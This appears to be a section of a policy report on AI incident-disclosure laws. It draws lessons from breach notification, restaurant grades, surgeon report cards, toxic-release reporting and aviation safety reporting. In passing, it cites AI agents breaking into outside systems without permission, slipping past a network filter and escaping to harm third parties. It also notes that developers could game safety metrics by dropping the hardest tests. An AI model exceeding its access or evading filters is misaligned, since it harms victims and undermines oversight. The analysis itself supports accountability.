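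OpenAI's approach would spare developers from filing different reports in California, New York and Illinois, and a single agency could compare all the reports. But it would also lock in whatever rules Congress managed to pass, in a year when states were already revising laws that had failed to cover the main incidents. ARI's plan lets states keep revising their laws, but it involves some duplication. For disclosure, the duplication seems tolerable, since a developer that has prepared one incident report can send it to three offices.

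The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, falls between the two. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would override state law on three specific functions, while an earlier bill had a much broader clause. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers must still comply with SB 53 until Congress acts or a court rules otherwise.

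## What disclosure rules have achieved in other industries

A disclosure law may not make anyone safer, even if it survives in court and catches most violators. Most of the evidence on this comes from older rules about stolen data, restaurants, surgeons, factories and aircraft. Disclosure can reduce harm in three ways. Users can change their choices, as when customers leave Larkfield after reading about the July theft. Firms can change their conduct, as when Larkfield tests its network filter so that it won't have a theft to report. Regulators can learn about risks, as when a state office notices that agents from three developers have got past the same filter.

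### Data breach notices and identity theft

The 50 states passed their breach notification laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison for 2002 to 2009, using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and found that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. An early draft, summarized in beSpacific's *Working Paper*, used data only to 2006 and found no statistically significant effect. A later draft estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%.

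The abstract describes the 6.1% as a fall in thefts caused by breaches, but the regression measured all reported identity theft. Breaches cause at most about 35% of the thefts whose cause is known. If the laws affected only those thefts, they must have prevented at least 17% of them, which is a large effect for notices that many people ignored. In one survey the draft cites, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

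A longer study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023), also found a drop in identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. It found no fall in the number or size of breaches either. However, the count of breaches is a poor measure of a notification law's effect, because the law also makes public some breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If breaches fell by a fifth while the share that became public rose from 60% to 75%, the public count would not change.

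The laws also differ from state to state, and *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimates the effect of each provision separately. It compares the identity theft rate in each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of the rates in states without it. Kesari chose the weights so that the average closely tracked the adopting state's rate before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterward.

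| Provision | Average change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| A state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Firms must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Firms must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Firms must notify consumers by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Firms must give notice even if they judge the risk to be low | +4.9% |

The effects vary widely around these averages, and reported theft rose in some states after they adopted a provision that reduced it in others. A state that adds a duty to notify its regulator may also be getting tougher on data security in other ways. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016), an earlier regression study, also associated some provisions with less identity theft and others with more.

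Kesari's method cannot show why a provision worked, but his results support giving information to organizations that can use it. A credit agency can flag a suspicious loan application, whereas a consumer may throw the notification letter away. This gives some support for notifying regulators, and intermediaries in general. The evidence that firms improved their security is weak.

The most useful result for AI may be Kesari's comparison of fixed deadlines with the usual standard, "without unreasonable delay", which closely resembles the wording of Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Most of the fixed deadlines were 45 to 90 days, so the study doesn't show whether 72 hours is better than 15 days. Surprisingly, theft rose where firms must report low-risk breaches, which is a reason for caution about a very broad trigger. Kesari considered whether the extra notices had simply prompted more people to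 file complaints, but found little support for that explanation.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. The study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illness with other digestive disorders. In a later article for the magazine *Choices*, Jin and Leslie reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions. A related analysis by Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) reported a 13.1% fall.

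These results became perhaps the most influential in the field. Nearly thirty jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) found that officials or commentators cited the health finding in 61% of the debates it identified, but it also showed that the finding was probably wrong.

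Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to twenty-six and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The longer series revealed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch. Illness was already falling before Los Angeles introduced its grades, and it fell just as fast in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades.

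| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had also introduced grades in 1998, and found almost the same "effect". Northern California was a misleading comparison group because it had largely escaped the outbreak. The analysis by Simon and colleagues has the same problem.

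The findings on inspection scores and customers still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. These results are therefore evidence for the user route and, less certainly, for the conduct route, since inspectors may also have become more generous once a grade affected a restaurant's income. It is unclear whether fewer people fell ill. A study of New York City's grades associated them with a 5.3% decline in salmonella infections, according to Healio (2018), but an association that small could easily have another cause.

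Little of this carries over to AI. Diners choose among thousands of restaurants, can read a letter grade at the door, and are the people who fall ill. Business customers have only a handful of frontier developers to choose from, and the victims of an escaped agent often have no connection to the developers or their customers. A letter grade would also need an inspection that measures danger well, which nobody has for AI. The correction may be the more useful lesson, because one outbreak happened to fall where it would mislead careful researchers, and lawmakers relied on their result for fifteen years.

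### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

New York in 1990 and Pennsylvania in 1992 began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and later by surgeon. The aim was to steer patients to better surgeons, but surgeons can lower their death rate by refusing patients who are likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very ill patients, of whom 20% die. On average, 3.8 of the 100 patients die. If the surgeon refuses to operate on the very ill patients, the published death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, although no patient has received better care. If 30% of the very ill die without surgery, total deaths among the 100 patients rise from 3.8 to 4.8, because three of the ten die instead of two.

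Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because a surgeon examining a patient can see risks that the formula leaves out. In a 1996 survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened in practice. They used Medicare records on elderly patients nationwide from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after publication. They followed everyone who came to hospital with a heart attack as well as patients who had surgery, because data on surgery patients alone would have missed the harm to those who were refused. They chose heart attacks because hospitals have little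 control over who has one. They measured how ill people were by their hospital use in the previous year.

After the report cards came out, surgery shifted toward healthier patients. Very ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit. But spending rose and health outcomes got worse overall, particularly for the sickest patients. Dranove and his co-authors concluded that the report cards did more harm than good in the short run.

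Not everyone accepts this. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among elderly bypass patients fell faster there than nationally. Both results cover only people who had the operation, so they don't show what happened to those who did not. Dranove's data end in 1994, when the reports were new. Kolstad (2013) later found that Pennsylvania surgeons improved after learning how they compared with their peers, and that this response was about four times as large as their response to the prospect of gaining or losing patients.

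There is therefore some evidence that disclosure improves conduct, but it is mixed, because surgeons improved their work and also avoided difficult cases. Few patients appear to have used the reports to choose a surgeon or hospital. In a 1998 survey of Pennsylvania bypass patients, also by Schneider and Epstein, only 12% had known about the reports before surgery, and fewer than 1% knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had much influence on their choice.

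An AI developer could avoid the tests most likely to reveal danger, much as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patient. The theory of disclosure predicts that a duty to publish can reduce testing, and the surgery study shows professionals responding to a published score in a similar way, with patients' lives at stake. A developer has even more freedom than a surgeon, because no one comes to it needing a particular test. If Larkfield had to publish the share of safety tests its model passed, it could raise the figure by dropping the hardest one.

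In 2006, New York began excluding some patients with cardiogenic shock, an often fatal condition, from its public figures on angioplasty, a less invasive heart treatment. Bangalore and colleagues (2016) found that doctors then treated more such patients, though still fewer than in states without public reporting. This supports requiring the most revealing AI tests but keeping their results confidential.

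### Factories and the Toxics Release Inventory

Since the late 1980s, American factories that use more than a set amount of any listed chemical have had to report how much of it they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes each factory's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The law does not limit the releases, but reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1998.

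Romanosky and colleagues summarize two studies of how share prices responded to companies' first emissions disclosures. Hamilton (1995) found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value, or 0.3%, on the day of the first disclosure. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies with the largest falls later reduced their emissions the most. This is the best evidence in this section that disclosure can change companies' conduct through outside pressure, although managers may also have cut pollution because they expected stricter laws.

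The inventory reduced releases by less than the reported 45%. Other environmental laws tightened in the same years, and because the rule applied across the country at once, there were no exempt states to compare. Factories also estimate their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that large reported drops did not always match the drops measured by government air monitors.

Factories could also leave the inventory by cutting their use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold. A factory that went from using 10,500 pounds to 9,500 would no longer have to report its releases, even if it released nearly as much as before. Bennear (2008) calculated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts.

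AI laws have similar thresholds, including the $500 million revenue line and the level of harm that makes an incident reportable. Fewer reports could mean that developers had become safer or that their lawyers had become better at describing incidents as too minor to report. Investor pressure may also be weaker in AI. A chemical company's releases can bring cleanup costs and lawsuits, whereas Google earns money from so many businesses that a break-in by one of its AI agents might barely affect its share price.

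The inventory's use of a common unit is worth copying. Factories report their benzene releases in pounds, so anyone can rank the factories or follow one over time. AI developers could also report comparable counts, such as how many outside systems their agents entered without permission, which would allow comparisons that a 60-page safety framework does not.

### Confidential reports in aviation

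In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA also punishes violations, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over as a neutral recipient. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, telephone the writer if they need more detail, and remove anything that would identify the people involved. They send back the part of the form with the writer's name as proof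 of filing. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

The proof of filing protects the writer from punishment. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the pilot reported within ten days
- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of qualification
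- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the past five years

The FAA also may not use the reports themselves to punish anyone, except for reports about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

NASA now receives around 100,000 aviation safety reports each year. They can show that a problem exists, how it develops, and the minimum number of times it has happened, but not how common it is. If reports of pilots misreading a runway sign rise from 400 to 800, pilots may be making twice as many of these mistakes, or the share who report them may have risen from 10% to 20%. Protection from penalties also skews the reports, because a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that a controller noticed. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often something happens.

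For the same reason, nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have all improved, and the program began everywhere at once, which left no comparison group. The evidence for the regulator route is a long record of specific hazards that one person reported and another fixed. That record is persuasive, but it doesn't measure the program's effect on the number of accidents.

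Collecting warnings also does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021, or about 13 a day, on which an airliner and a helicopter had come close near that airport. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The government already had these records before the collision, but it had left the helicopter route open.

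The aviation model is the most promising of the five for near misses inside AI companies, with two adjustments. Removing names would conceal a pilot's identity much better than that of one of a handful of AI developers. The aviation model also mainly protects individuals. An AI equivalent would let a Larkfield engineer report the failed filter to a neutral body without Larkfield's permission. For companies, the FAA runs a separate program that usually waives fines for an accidental violation if the airline reports it before the FAA discovers it and the airline then fixes the cause.

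The recipient might not need new powers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could handle many of the problems such reports reveal, and that the reports would show where new powers are needed.

### Whether mandated disclosure usually fails

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that most mandatory disclosure laws do not work. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they surveyed duties to inform people about loans, medical treatment, privacy and many other subjects, and judged the method a "spectacular failure".

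They argue that disclosure works only if five steps all succeed: lawmakers must pick the right facts, firms must present them clearly, and people must read them, understand them, and make a better decision as a result. If each step independently works 70% of the time, all five succeed about 17% of the time. Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because they cost the government little and offend almost nobody. Having passed one, lawmakers may feel less need for a rule that would work.

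Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful in an earlier book, *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure succeeds when it completes a cycle. People have to get the information when they are making a decision, in a form they can use, and it has to change what they do. The firm then has to notice the change and have a reason to respond. They call rules designed this way targeted transparency.

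One of their examples of failure is the color-coded terrorism alert that the US government introduced in 2002. The public learned that the danger had risen from yellow to orange, but not where the danger was or what to do about it. A public announcement that a model has reached a company's "high" risk tier for hacking would have much the same defect.

Restaurant grades were their model of success, and they relied entirely on the evidence from Los Angeles, according to Ho and colleagues, so the correction weakens their best case. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider had once treated the grades as a good example of simplicity, though they later doubted the 20% figure. The remaining finding is that a simple grade changed where people ate, but there is no good evidence that it made them healthier.

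The two accounts conflict less over AI than they seem to, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize notices to ordinary people facing unfamiliar choices. Their criticism applies fully to the safety frameworks that developers publish. Few members of the public will read one, and those who do can rarely act on it, although a watchdog group or a journalist can. The criticism applies much less to a phone call telling the billing firm which passwords to change, since the recipient is an expert with one urgent task. A confidential report to a regulator falls between the two. Few steps separate the report from action, but the collision near Washington shows that a regulator can still fail to act.

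### Measuring the effect of an AI disclosure law

No study published by December 2026 appears to have measured whether an AI disclosure law reduced harm. The closest is *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), which examined a much narrower New York City law. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits for racial and sex bias. Student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. This is an incomplete measure of compliance because the law lets employers decide whether their software counts, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is violating the law or exempt from it. The study did not test whether hiring became fairer.

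Frontier AI laws will be harder to evaluate than any of the older rules. Breach notification laws apply based on where the consumer lives, so researchers could compare states. SB 53 covers a developer's conduct as a whole, and the same few companies will soon also have to comply with laws in New York and Illinois, which leaves no similar companies outside the law for comparison. Comparing companies that signed the EU Code with those that refused would also be unreliable, because the two groups differ in ways that probably affect their safety.

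Serious AI incidents are also too rare for researchers to tell easily whether a disclosure law has reduced them. Ho and colleagues, who studied Los Angeles to plan a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness were so few and erratic that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect. Suppose serious AI incidents happen independently at an average of four a year, and a law cuts the average to two. Researchers would need about 12 years of data before the law and 12 years after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, and AI will change during those 24 years.

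Researchers could measure intermediate results much sooner, such as the number of days between an agent's break-in and the victim being notified, or the share of incidents that the developer found before an outsider did. But these measures can improve for reasons other than a disclosure law. OpenAI told the New South Wales government about one hack much faster than it had told the federal government about the Medicare breach, although Australia had no reporting law in either case. If parliament had passed one between the two incidents, researchers who simply compared notification times before and after would have wrongly credited the law.
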